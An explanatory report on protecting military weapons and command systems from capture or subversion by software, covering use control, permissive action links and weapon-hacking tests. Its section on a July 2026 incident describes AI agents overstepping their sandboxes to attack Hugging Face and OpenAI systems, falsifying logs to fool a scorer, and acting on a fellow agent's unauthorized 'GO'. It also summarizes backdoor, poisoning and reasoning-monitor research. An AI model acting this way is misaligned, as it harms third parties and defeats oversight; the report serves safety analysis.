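# Designing military AI systems to resist capture or subversion by rogue software

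## Unauthorized use of weapons: the problem and the basic terms

Armed forces have always had to keep people from using weapons without authorization. Nuclear weapons made the problem acute, and the United States responded by developing a discipline called use control, which covers the devices and procedures that allow authorized use of a weapon and prevent any other use. Software now raises the problem in a different form. Programs pick out targets in video, recommend strikes and relay orders, and in some weapons they make the final choice of target. Whoever controls such a program may be able to use the weapon without the consent of the people responsible for it. The program could conceivably do so with nobody controlling it.

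An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The Pentagon's rules for such weapons are in Directive 3000.09. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) describes a recent example, a Swedish drone whose AI chose a target and bombed it, relying on a map that a human had drawn. Other military AI does not fire weapons but is part of the command system, meaning the people, software and communications through which commanders receive information and give orders.

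### From sensor to weapon

In a simple strike, a drone's camera films a road. Software examines the video, marks one vehicle as a missile launcher and passes its location up the chain of command. A commander looks at the marked image, considers whether the rules of engagement permit an attack and approves one. The command system sends the order and the coordinates to an armed aircraft. The aircraft fires a missile, and the missile's onboard computer guides it to the vehicle.

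Software runs at every step here, but what it could do wrong depends on whether it acts before or after the commander's decision. Before the decision, bad software can only mislead. It might mark a bus as a launcher, or leave the ambulance beside it off the screen. The commander then gives a real order based on false information, and the order passes every later check because it was properly issued. After the decision, software can act without authority. The program that carries orders could send one that no commander gave or change the coordinates in a real one, and the missile's computer could steer it to a different target. In an autonomous weapon, the human decision comes at activation, before the sensor has found anything. The same software then identifies the target and acts on the identification, with no person in between to notice a mistake.

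A designer who wants to stop unauthorized acts looks for a mandatory path, a step that every use of the weapon must pass through, so that blocking it blocks all use. The mechanism that releases the missile from the aircraft is a good candidate. The commander's screen is a poor one because software between the screen and the weapon could start an attack without displaying it.

### Capture and subversion

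In capture, an outside party or program gains command of a weapon or command system. Ukrinform's *SOF unit seizes Russian recon drone in Chernihiv region* reports that Ukrainian special forces, by their own account, took control of a Russian Takhion reconnaissance drone by electronic means and landed it in good condition on their own side of the border. An outsider can also gain partial control, for example by pushing a drone off course without commanding it. *How Russia is turning Ukraine’s drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Lithuania accused Russia in May 2026 of using false satellite-navigation signals to steer Ukrainian strike drones into NATO airspace. One had hit an oil depot on May 7 and exploded in Latvia, a country that nobody had authorized it to strike.

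In subversion, a system's own software acts against its owners while appearing to serve them, because someone altered it or because of how someone trained it. The idea is older than modern AI. *Subversion as a Threat in Information Warfare*, by Anderson, Irvine and Schell, takes its definition from a 1980 study by Myers, who wrote of the "covert and methodical undermining" of a system's controls during the system's lifetime. The paper contrasts penetration, in which the attacker finds an existing flaw, with subversion, in which the attacker plants one and can do so at any stage from design to delivery to maintenance.

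Their most dramatic example is the sabotage of a Soviet oil pipeline. In 1981 Washington learned that the KGB was collecting Western technology, and American agencies slipped doctored control equipment into the supply. The equipment passed inspection, went into service and later caused an enormous explosion. Soviet engineers then had to suspect everything else they had stolen, and some stopped or delayed their work. Anderson and colleagues cite a press account for the doctored equipment and the explosion. It was published in 2004, more than twenty years after the operation began, so that part of the story is better treated as an illustration than as established history.

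The owner of a captured drone may well notice that it has stopped obeying, but a subverted system can keep obeying and passing its tests until a critical moment. Anderson and colleagues argue that testing cannot rule this out, and illustrate the point with a scenario from the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra. A tester must establish that a sealed box correctly adds every possible pair of 72-bit numbers. There are 2^144 such pairs, or about 2 × 10^43, so a box that went wrong on one chosen pair would pass any feasible amount of testing. The images and text that go into an AI model contain far more than 144 bits.

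### Four sources of unauthorized use

Unauthorized use of weapons can start with an outside attacker, a disloyal insider, a model that someone tampered with during training or in the supply chain, or a misaligned model acting on its own.

The drones over Ukraine and the Baltic are examples of the familiar case, an attacker from outside. An insider is harder to guard against because some of his access is legitimate. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper on computers with many users, says the biggest complication is that the intruder may be "an otherwise legitimate user." The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* describes how the United States guards its nuclear weapons against insiders. Officials investigate the background, health and work record of everyone who will handle the weapons, and keep re-evaluating them afterward. Under a two-person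 rule, nobody has access to a weapon alone, and each of the two must know the task well enough to detect a wrong or unauthorized act. The department's *DoD Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2013), a standing directive, adds that people with access to secret information about how a weapon might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse may not serve on a two-person team that could gain access to one.

Someone can subvert an AI system by tampering with its model at a supplier, months before any harm occurs, even if every operator is loyal and the network is free of intruders. A misaligned AI, one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, may cause harm without any hostile person being involved. The best-known military story of this kind is hypothetical. In 2023 an Air Force official's remarks about a rogue drone that targeted humans spread around the world, but Demarest (2023), in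 *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral*, reported that they described a "thought experiment."

A lock with a secret code addresses only part of this list. American nuclear weapons have one, the permissive action link (PAL). Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that the purpose of coded systems is to "separate possession from usability." The lock stops an outsider who seizes a weapon and an insider who guards one without having the code, but it does not stop an insider who has the code. It also offers little protection from bad software. If a tampered or misaligned model misleads the commander, a loyal officer will enter a genuine code in good faith. Once the weapon is unlocked, the code does not control where the onboard software sends it. The lock does help if software tries to start an attack by itself,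 provided that the software cannot access the code and the attack cannot bypass the locked part.

### Always and never

The Department of Defense requires that a nuclear weapon always detonate on its target when the president authorizes it, and "never detonate in any other environment or for any other reason." Insiders call this the always/never rule. Any weapon, even when the stakes are lower, must likewise always work when authorized and never work otherwise. Specialists call the "always" half positive control and the "never" half negative control. The Nautilus Institute's *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?* classifies the command arrangements of nuclear states by the balance between the two.

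There are two ways to be right and two ways to be wrong:

| | Weapon works | Weapon does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Use authorized | Correct | Breaks "always" |
| Use not authorized | Breaks "never" | Correct |

With a given set of checks, a stricter approval rule strengthens "never" but weakens "always." Suppose, for illustration, that each of two checks wrongly refuses 1 valid order in 100 and wrongly accepts 1 false order in 100, and that their mistakes are independent. If both must approve, only 1 false order in 10,000 gets through (0.01 × 0.01), but about 2 valid orders in 100 are refused (1 − 0.99²). If approval by either check is enough, the figures swap, so about 2 false orders in 100 get through and only 1 valid order in 10,000 is refused. Better checks can reduce both errors.

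The United States made the opposite trade early in the Cold War. Planners feared that a surprise attack would kill the president or cut communications before anyone could give an order, so President Eisenhower authorized certain commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons in set circumstances. Up to seven senior commanders held such authority between his administration and Gerald Ford's, according to Feaver and Geers. The arrangement served "always" but weakened "never," because a commander who must be able to act without Washington needs everything that goes into a valid order, even when the set circumstances have not arisen. He can, as they put it, "make an unauthorized use look authorized." In 1976 Washington reportedly planned to withdraw some or all of these powers, and it is not publicly known whether any remain.

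An autonomous weapon that can keep fighting after jamming cuts its radio link involves a similar tradeoff. It carries its authorization with it, and its commanders may be unable to revoke that authorization.

### Safety, security and use control

American nuclear practice uses "surety" as the umbrella term for weapon safety, security and use control. Safety deals with accidents such as fires, lightning strikes and aircraft crashes. Security deals with adversaries who want to steal, damage or gain access to a weapon, and it relies heavily on guards, barriers and screened staff. Use control lets authorized orders to use the weapon through and stops deliberate misuse.

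Safety and protection against deliberate misuse call for different kinds of evidence. The handbook sets a numerical requirement for safety. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it, the chance of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per credible accident. The handbook sets no such figure for deliberate misuse, and it is hard to see how it could, because an adversary, unlike lightning, will search for the rare case in which the protections fail.

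The official definitions of use control are correspondingly modest. The Department of Defense directive describes measures that "prevent or delay" unauthorized use, and the Department of Energy's glossary entry *Use Control* uses the similar phrase "precluding or delaying." Delay is useful because it gives guards time to recover a stolen weapon. The directive's glossary defines "prevent" as minimizing the possibility of an event, and adds that this does not imply absolute assurance.

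A misaligned AI doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. Nobody intends the harm, so it resembles an accident. But the system may keep pursuing its aim and find ways around obstacles, in which case odds calculated for random faults are of little use.

### Four principles from 1975

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, so they offered eight design principles to make flaws fewer and less serious. They described the principles as warnings more than absolute rules. Four of them matter most for weapons.

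One of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, complete mediation, is to check every access to every object. It applies during normal operation and also during startup, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, when designers tend to be less careful. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier approval, because the authority behind it may have changed since. For a weapon, complete mediation means putting the check on a path that every request to use the weapon must take.

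Saltzer and Schroeder's rule for doubtful cases is to deny by default, so the system refuses everything that someone has not explicitly permitted. This makes mistakes easier to find. If a designer forgets to grant a permission, a legitimate user will be refused and complain. If the system instead allows everything except what is on a list of forbidden acts, an act missing from the list remains possible, and normal use may never reveal the omission. Saltzer and Schroeder could call a refusal "a safe situation" because they were writing about computer files. A weapon that refuses a valid order in battle violates the "always" requirement, and its crew may not discover the mistake until then.

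They also wanted the protection mechanism to be as small and simple as possible. Ordinary use does not reveal security holes, so people have to inspect the software line by line and examine the hardware, which they can do only if the mechanism is small. The trusted core needs this inspection. It is the small set of components that must work correctly for a safeguard to hold, whatever the rest of the system does. If a release mechanism opens only for a valid code, the mechanism and the code checker belong to the core. The targeting software can then be huge and poorly understood without being able to open the release, although it can still mislead the person who holds the code.

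The standard term in computer security for a checker of this sort is "reference monitor." CSF Tools' *AC-25* reproduces the US government's requirement that the monitor be tamperproof, always invoked and small enough to analyze and test completely. The entry does not assign this control to any standard baseline, even the one for high-impact systems, so each agency decides whether to use a reference monitor.

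The last of the four is separation of privilege, which means requiring more than one key. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the observation to Roger Needham. If different people or programs hold the keys, no "single accident, deception, or breach of trust" is enough to get in. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the defense system that fires a nuclear weapon only when two people give the correct command. The benefit depends on the keys being independent, as in the arithmetic above. If a corrupted model draws the target display that both officers watch, both are exposed to the same deception, and the second key adds very little.

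## Evidence that weapon software and AI agents can escape their owners' control

There is no public case of an AI system taking over a weapon, so evidence on whether one could must come from related cases in which people broke into weapon software, AI agents broke out of a test environment, or researchers planted hidden behavior in a model.

### Test attacks on American weapons

The best evidence about weapons comes from the Pentagon's own attempts to hack them before they enter service. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed tests from 2012 to 2017. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reports that nearly every major program that went through operational testing in those years had flaws serious enough to threaten its mission. Two testers got into one weapon system in an hour and had full control of it in a day. Another team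 made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue, and a third took over the operators' terminals and could see whatever the operators saw.

Operators often failed to notice that testers had broken into their systems. One test team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity obvious. In one system the intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it. In another, the testers briefly disabled the system, and the operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. Some known flaws also went unfixed. One program had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities found in its previous assessment, and the testers used uncorrected ones to take control again.

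These figures may not describe the weapons that troops received, because the systems were still in development and their makers may have repaired the flaws before delivery. GAO withheld the names of the systems, so outsiders can't check. A Pentagon test official also told GAO that the time needed to break in is a poor measure of security, because a determined adversary can spend months or years trying.

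Some program managers thought the tests that GAO reviewed were too hard because the testers had more information and access than a real attacker would. Officials at the test organizations and the National Security Agency disagreed. They said this advantage makes up for the testers' deadlines and budgets, which real attackers don't face. One team had only 41 hours with its system. The tests also left out counterfeit parts, so they provide little evidence about subversion through the supply chain.

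Three years later the Pentagon was testing more, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found that three of five programs it examined had signed contracts with no cybersecurity requirements. The Pentagon's own guidance states that "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it." The Army issued guidance on writing such requirements in 2022. The Navy, which is also responsible for the Marine Corps, expects to finish its version by the end of fiscal year 2028.

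The most recent testing figures, in GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), show that fewer major programs were completing key cybersecurity assessments on time than a year earlier. Of 19 programs on a fast-track route meant to produce results within five years, only four had done the recommended assessments or planned to do them before moving to the next stage. The Air Force is fitting the nuclear-capable B-52 bomber with a new radar and new engines, and it plans to run two key cybersecurity tests for each project only after production has started. GAO notes that late testing leaves less time and money for repairs. However, GAO assessed the programs against guidance that the Pentagon has since replaced, and several programs do intend to test eventually.

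The results of completed tests look somewhat better. The Pentagon's independent testing office (DOT&E) judges whether systems would survive missiles, jamming and hacking in combat. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) rated 6 of that year's 12 systems survivable, compared with 40 of 132 over the previous nine years. Four were not survivable and two were only partly so, mainly because of weaknesses to cyberattack. Twelve systems are too few to establish a trend, and the office is less able to look for one after losing nearly 100 civilian posts in 2025. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports GAO's warning that troops could now receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls."

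### Two drone incidents in 2011

There is little public evidence from outside testing, and much of it is disputed. *Computer Virus Hits U.S. Drone Fleet* (Shachtman, Wired, October 2011) reported that malware had infected computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where crews remotely fly Predator and Reaper drones, and that it kept returning after technicians removed it. The Air Force replied a few days later that the malware was a common password stealer, more a nuisance than a threat. It said the infected machines supported drone operations but were separate from the flight controls, and that pilots could fly safely throughout. The malware apparently reached the armed drone fleet's ground equipment by accident, since there is no public evidence that its writer was targeting drones. No drone is known to have done anything its crew had not ordered.

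The other case may have been a real capture. In December 2011 Iran showed a largely intact American RQ-170 on television. The RQ-170 is a stealthy, unarmed reconnaissance drone and was one of the most secret aircraft in the American fleet. *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer* (Peterson and Faramarzi, 2011), in the Christian Science Monitor, quoted an engineer who said that Iranian specialists had taken over the aircraft electronically and landed it inside Iran. American officials acknowledged that the operators had lost control of a drone, but attributed the loss to a malfunction. Neither government has released the data that would settle the matter.

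### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

People were behind all of those intrusions. The clearest case of AI agents breaking into other people's computers without being told to began in July 2026 as a routine test, when OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. Each task gives an agent, meaning a model that can run programs and work through many steps on its own, a piece of software to break into. The agent proves it has succeeded by returning a string of characters called a flag. Some of the tasks turned out to be impossible. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended each to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no internet access.

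Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found one another in the process. Two employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used an improvised message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets.

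OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained complete control of one and obtained some private data. The agents then turned back to OpenAI's own network, and by July 19 they had administrator access to one of its research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know its agents were hacking Hugging Face. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on their own systems on July 19 and linked it to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day.

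OpenAI could read the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked, and it contains no sign that they wanted to harm anyone. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI puts more weight on a simpler kind of cheating and names searching for solutions online as a primary driver. The two accounts differ in emphasis. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, lists both motives in a summary published under the same title and says that tricking the scorer was the more common. On either account, the agents were trying to score well on a task that people had given them. They already had a way to produce the flags but believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version made no such check, so breaking into Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

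The most instructive episode for weapons concerns authorization. One agent was about to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system but paused, noting in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the action, then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent went ahead, writing, "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!" Saltzer and Schroeder's demand for a foolproof way to identify the source of every request addresses this situation, but the agent had no such method.

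The agents also worked on falsifying the records of their actions. METR found false entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small trials, and the agents' reasoning concerned the automated scorer, not human readers. Still, investigators reconstructing a weapon's actions from its log would need to know that the weapon's software could not have edited the log.

A minority of agents read the board, called the activity unethical in their reasoning and left. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon joined the attack, even though agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it fell outside their assigned tasks.

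OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot," but also gives reasons why it might not happen elsewhere. The agents had fewer safeguards than the company's public products. OpenAI had not switched on the monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of trouble. It estimates that, if they had been on, they would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. In a later experiment, the instructions and software that surround the public ChatGPT reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

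The company made these estimates itself, after the fact, when it knew what to look for. The outside investigators had no mandate to assess the safeguards and could not question the main model involved. They had so much material that they left much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. Better monitoring might not have been enough. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know about the board or grasp its importance.

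Smaller incidents of this kind are fairly common. METR has documented dozens across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic, for example, has reported agents that escaped their sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

### Models with hidden behavior

Unlike OpenAI's agents, which left a long written trail, a model that someone has tampered with may leave none, because the planted behavior can lie dormant until a particular input triggers it. Researchers call this a backdoor. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues built models with backdoors that survived the training developers normally use to make models safe. Training the models on examples meant to provoke the bad behavior could backfire by teaching them to recognize the trigger more precisely and behave well the rest of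 the time.

More recent work suggests that planting a backdoor takes less poisoned data than experts had assumed. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 doctored documents were enough for every size of model they tried, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The common view had been that an attacker would need to control a certain share of the training data, which would become harder as models grew and trained on more text. The planted behavior in the main experiments was harmless, since the models only produced gibberish when triggered. It is not yet known whether the result holds for much larger models, or for more complicated behavior such as misidentifying one kind of vehicle.

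Inspecting training data is a limited defense, because a model can acquire traits from data that shows no obvious sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave one model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, although nothing in them referred to owls. Harmful tendencies also passed from one model to another, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The effect appeared only when both models derived from the same original model (or a very similar one). This condition reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because developers often train new models on the output of older ones from the same family.

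Testing the finished model works better if the testers have enough access to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that can search for a backdoor without knowing the trigger in advance. The scanner requires access to the model's files and works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

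A military customer may well be in the fourth team's position, because a supplier may be unwilling to hand over its model's files and training data. The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare* notes that the Pentagon increasingly depends on privately developed software that was not designed for military use. However, the tampered models in these studies were all made in the laboratory, and no tampered military model is publicly known.

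### From servers to weapons

Human testers took control of weapon systems with fairly simple tools. AI agents have broken into professionally run servers through previously unknown flaws, and the models keep improving. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Together, these findings suggest that an agent that capable could probably break into a badly defended weapon if it had a route to it.

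The first weakness in this argument is that an agent may have no route to a weapon. Hugging Face's servers are on the internet, and many weapons have no direct connection to it. GAO found that weapons have more ways in than their program offices tend to realize, including radio and radar receivers, but an agent would still have to reach one of them. The agents in July were also unusual. OpenAI had set them to work on hacking, with reduced safeguards and an enormous amount of computing power, and the computer inside a missile could not run anything like them. Even an agent that got into a weapon's computer could not use it to fire the weapon if the release mechanism had a lock that the computer couldn't open.

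The evidence indicates that AI agents can exceed their authority without being told to, even when they acknowledge the limit in their reasoning, and that their owners may not find out for days. Written instructions are therefore an inadequate safeguard for an agent connected to a weapon. The evidence provides no basis for estimating how likely such an agent would be to misuse the weapon.

Skeptics think ordinary hacking and error are larger dangers than rogue AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they consider, though their analysis excludes military AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) doubts that the American military can soon build AI into physical autonomous systems on the scale its leaders and suppliers describe. But The Record quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff,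 as saying that autonomous weapons will be a "key and essential part of everything we do."

Military software has a longer record of causing harm through error than through hacking. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, though no one had hacked the system. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005) found that the system operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust the software. Members of Congress have since asked the Pentagon whether AI played a part in a deadly strike on an Iranian school. Many new weapons also work poorly. In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found only 3 of 13 systems fully suitable for use, and it lists immature software and poor reliability among the common problems. The Brennan Center, a law and policy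 institute, argues that the Pentagon's cuts to testing have made it harder to be sure that military AI will perform as promised.

The skeptics are right about the cases known so far. Mistakes have killed people, and human testers have taken control of weapon systems, but there is no public case of a rogue AI killing anyone with a weapon or taking control of one. This comparison is biased, though, because it counts only what somebody noticed. It would miss a backdoor that nobody has triggered yet, whereas a Patriot that shoots down a friendly aircraft leaves wreckage and prompts an inquiry.

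## Permissive action links: code locks on American nuclear weapons

The permissive action link (PAL), the code lock on American nuclear weapons, dates from the 1960s, when the worry was about people rather than software. Its history shows how to engineer a good lock and how an armed service can install one yet get little protection from it.

### American weapons in allied hands

In the 1950s American planners feared that Soviet armor would overrun Western Europe, and it was politically impossible to keep an army there big enough to stop it. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) sums up their answer as NATO, nuclear weapons, and NATO members with nuclear weapons. Under American law only the president could decide to use the weapons, and American troops were supposed to keep custody of them until he did.

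American custody of nuclear weapons abroad could be very weak. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* opens with an account by Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, of a visit to airfields in Germany and Turkey. Aircraft stood on the runway with working nuclear weapons aboard and foreign pilots in the cockpits. The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. When the visitors asked the sentry at the German field what he would do if the pilot took off, he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb instead.

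Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy made that tour and came home convinced that American custody of the weapons was only nominal. Agnew suggested putting an electronic device on each weapon, with Americans holding the master control. In the spring of 1961 Sandia, the laboratory that engineers most of the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, showed Congress a prototype electromechanical lock. Bellovin gives the original name as "Prohibited Action Link."

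Kennedy took up the problem within three months of taking office. The Federation of American Scientists' *NSAM List* includes a presidential memorandum of April 6, 1961, on securing NATO's nuclear weapons "against unauthorized use." According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending more weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. During the Berlin crisis that August, Kennedy asked a task force under General Earle Partridge for urgent advice. Secretary of State Dean Rusk passed on its preliminary answer in *NATO Nuclear Safeguards*, an October 1961 memorandum. The task force thought the safeguards against accidental detonation and hostile seizure were adequate, but it recommended some improvements.

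Kennedy went ahead anyway, and on June 6, 1962, he signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), which committed the government to buying locks for all the nuclear weapons it had sent or would send to NATO commands. Wiesner had offered him five options a week earlier. The narrowest covered Jupiter missiles in Turkey and Italy and the bombs for allied aircraft on alert, and would have cost about $3 million and taken until June 1963. Kennedy chose the widest, which would cost about $23 million and was due to be finished in August 1964. It covered American forces as well as allied ones, weapons based in Britain, and bombs for naval aircraft on carriers in European waters. But Wiesner had no lock to offer for the Davy Crockett, a battlefield missile whose small size presented "a particularly difficult problem."

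Wiesner also pointed out that any level of command could hold the codes. In an emergency, he wrote, the government could release them to the American officer guarding the weapons in the field, and so return to the "readiness and control that exists today." He meant this to reassure, but it was also the scheme's main weakness, since a lock does not restrain a guard who has the code. Kennedy's order specified which weapons would get locks, but not how far from the weapons the codes would be kept.

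### Whom the locks were meant to stop

Wiesner listed four things that a lock might achieve, in order of increasing technical difficulty. It could stop one deranged individual, meet the legal and political requirements of American control, prevent American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or in battle, and make a weapon useless to an organized group or a foreign power that seized it. He thought that existing measures already met the first aim in part, but that nobody could fully meet the last until engineers had built weapons that would destroy themselves when someone tampered with the lock.

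Sources disagree about which of these aims drove the decision. In a message to a cryptography mailing list, Bellovin (2004) argued that PALs were a response to the danger that allies or invading troops would physically capture the weapons, and had nothing to do with American launch officers. He added that Kennedy could never have persuaded Congress to accept them as a check on his own military. Anderson writes that the government justified the policy to Congress as protection against foreigners, but that Wiesner worried most about a crazed American officer.

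Anderson's argument relies too heavily on the order of the list, which reflects difficulty, not importance. Wiesner wrote that he had not designed his proposal around any one aim. But Bellovin's version is also too simple. Wiesner predicted that the locks would "certainly deter unauthorized use by military forces holding the weapons," and Kennedy chose an option that put locks on American troops' weapons as well as everyone else's. That choice isn't conclusive, since the Soviets could have overrun American units too. The publisher's summary of Stein and Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), the first book on the locks' origins, cites concerns about accidents, terrorists, allies and battlefield commanders acting on their own. The safest conclusion is that the allies and the fear of capture provided the political push, and that the program's designers knew it would restrain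 Americans too.

Memorandum 160 did not cover some of the Americans who caused the most worry. It applied to weapons for NATO commands, so it did nothing about the missiles that General Thomas Power controlled in the United States. Power ran the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which was responsible for the long-range bombers and land-based missiles. Bellovin quotes General Lauris Norstad as saying, "I used to worry that General Power was not stable," though other accounts credit the remark to General Horace Wade.

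### What is public about the locks

The first program used two kinds of lock. Most aircraft bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock, which required a preset number before the weapon would work. Some bombs could not easily take one, so Wiesner proposed mechanical combination locks for them as a stopgap. The newest locks contain a microprocessor, according to Bellovin, though they may still have a mechanical part.

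The codes have grown from four digits, according to Anderson's chapter, to six or twelve, according to Bellovin. Twelve is probably close to the practical limit, because the weapons laboratories found that people could not use longer passwords under battlefield conditions.

These codes are short by the standards of computer security. A 6-digit code has a million possible values and a 12-digit code has a trillion. They are workable because a weapon permanently disables itself after too many wrong entries. The permitted number of tries is not public. If it were five, someone guessing blindly would have 5 chances in a million against the shorter code and 5 in a trillion against the longer one. The limit conflicts with the "always" requirement, because a crew that keeps mistyping a genuine code will lose the use of its weapon.

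Different groups of weapons have different codes, and there are separate codes for disarming a weapon, testing it and changing its code. According to Anderson's chapter, using one code for the entire arsenal would be reckless because technicians have to open weapons for maintenance, which might expose the code. Presidents also came to want more selective options as American doctrine moved from massive retaliation toward measured responses in the 1960s and 1970s. A president might now want to unlock, say, all the nuclear artillery in Germany and nothing else. The system therefore has to turn one high-level order into many separate unlock codes, in a way that prevents a technician who learns the code for one bomb from working back to the code for all of them.

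Anderson reports that American systems now use public-key cryptography to do this. Public-key cryptography uses paired keys, so a person can hold the key that checks or locks a message without holding the one that signs or unlocks it. Bellovin looked for the technique in the locks themselves and found evidence only of a prototype from the late 1980s that never entered service. Both accounts may be right, since Anderson is describing the wider system that manages the codes and wrote later than Bellovin.

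According to Bellovin, the president carries a card with codes that prove who he is but, contrary to common belief, does not carry the codes that unlock the weapons. He says some of the unlock codes are stored in encrypted form at air bases, and suggests that a valid launch message could include the key that decrypts them. If he is right, an intruder would need both the stored codes and a valid message to get a working unlock code this way.

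### Bellovin's guess and his lesson for designers

The internal workings of a PAL are secret. Bellovin, who has never held a security clearance, relied on library books, Sandia's technical papers and redacted government documents, and at the end he wrote, "I still don't know anything definite on how PALs work." In the abstract of his talk *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, he offers only to "speculate." His best guess is that the lock interrupts an electrical path needed for detonation, behind a tamper-resistant barrier. He thinks the code may also be used to decrypt signals inside newer weapons. Part of his evidence is an analogy with better-documented safety devices, which keep a weapon inert until they receive a distinctive signal of human intent.

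Bellovin's lesson for designers, which depends much less on the details, is to "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it." In a nuclear weapon, that path is a step every detonation must go through. Bellovin also noticed that the published safety work concentrates on self-contained modules, whose properties engineers can analyze in detail and which work whatever the rest of the weapon does. He recognized these modules as the counterpart of the trusted core in computer security.

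He adds that "the vital secret isn't within the module." An enemy who captures a weapon and takes it apart learns how the lock is built but does not find the code. A program running on the weapon's own computer could not find it there either. The protection against rogue software therefore depends on how well the weapon is separated from the people or command system that hold the code.

Nuclear weapons, however, are unusually easy to control with a code lock. A nuclear weapon explodes once, after a single presidential decision, so one code can authorize its use. An air-defense battery may have to fire at dozens of targets within minutes. A code that unlocks the battery for an hour leaves its software free to make bad firing decisions throughout that time, and a new code for each shot might arrive too late.

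### Why officers objected and why many came round

According to Bellovin, officers fought the locks because they resented the suggestion that the American military could not be trusted and feared that the locks would make weapons unreliable. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) adds that senior generals considered Kennedy too young, too inexperienced and too liberal, and took his order as a sign that he distrusted them.

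Wiesner had tried to answer the worry about reliability before Kennedy signed. He wrote that the equipment was simple and that people now generally agreed it would not make the weapons less dependable. But he conceded that a locked weapon would not work if the code failed to arrive from headquarters, which he called a "communication and management problem." An officer on the West German border might have considered the problem more serious, because he was training for a war in which the enemy would try to destroy the headquarters and radio links on the first day.

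The generals eventually accepted the locks in Europe because the locks made it safer to place nuclear weapons near the front. The West German frontier was, in Bellovin's words, "indefensible against a massive armored invasion," yet no government could admit to planning a retreat from it. Nuclear artillery shells and land mines seemed to be the solution, but they had to be with the forward units, which the Soviets would overrun first. There was also a risk that a desperate junior officer would use his weapon without permission. With code locks on the weapons, commanders had much less fear of either outcome.

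### A slow rollout

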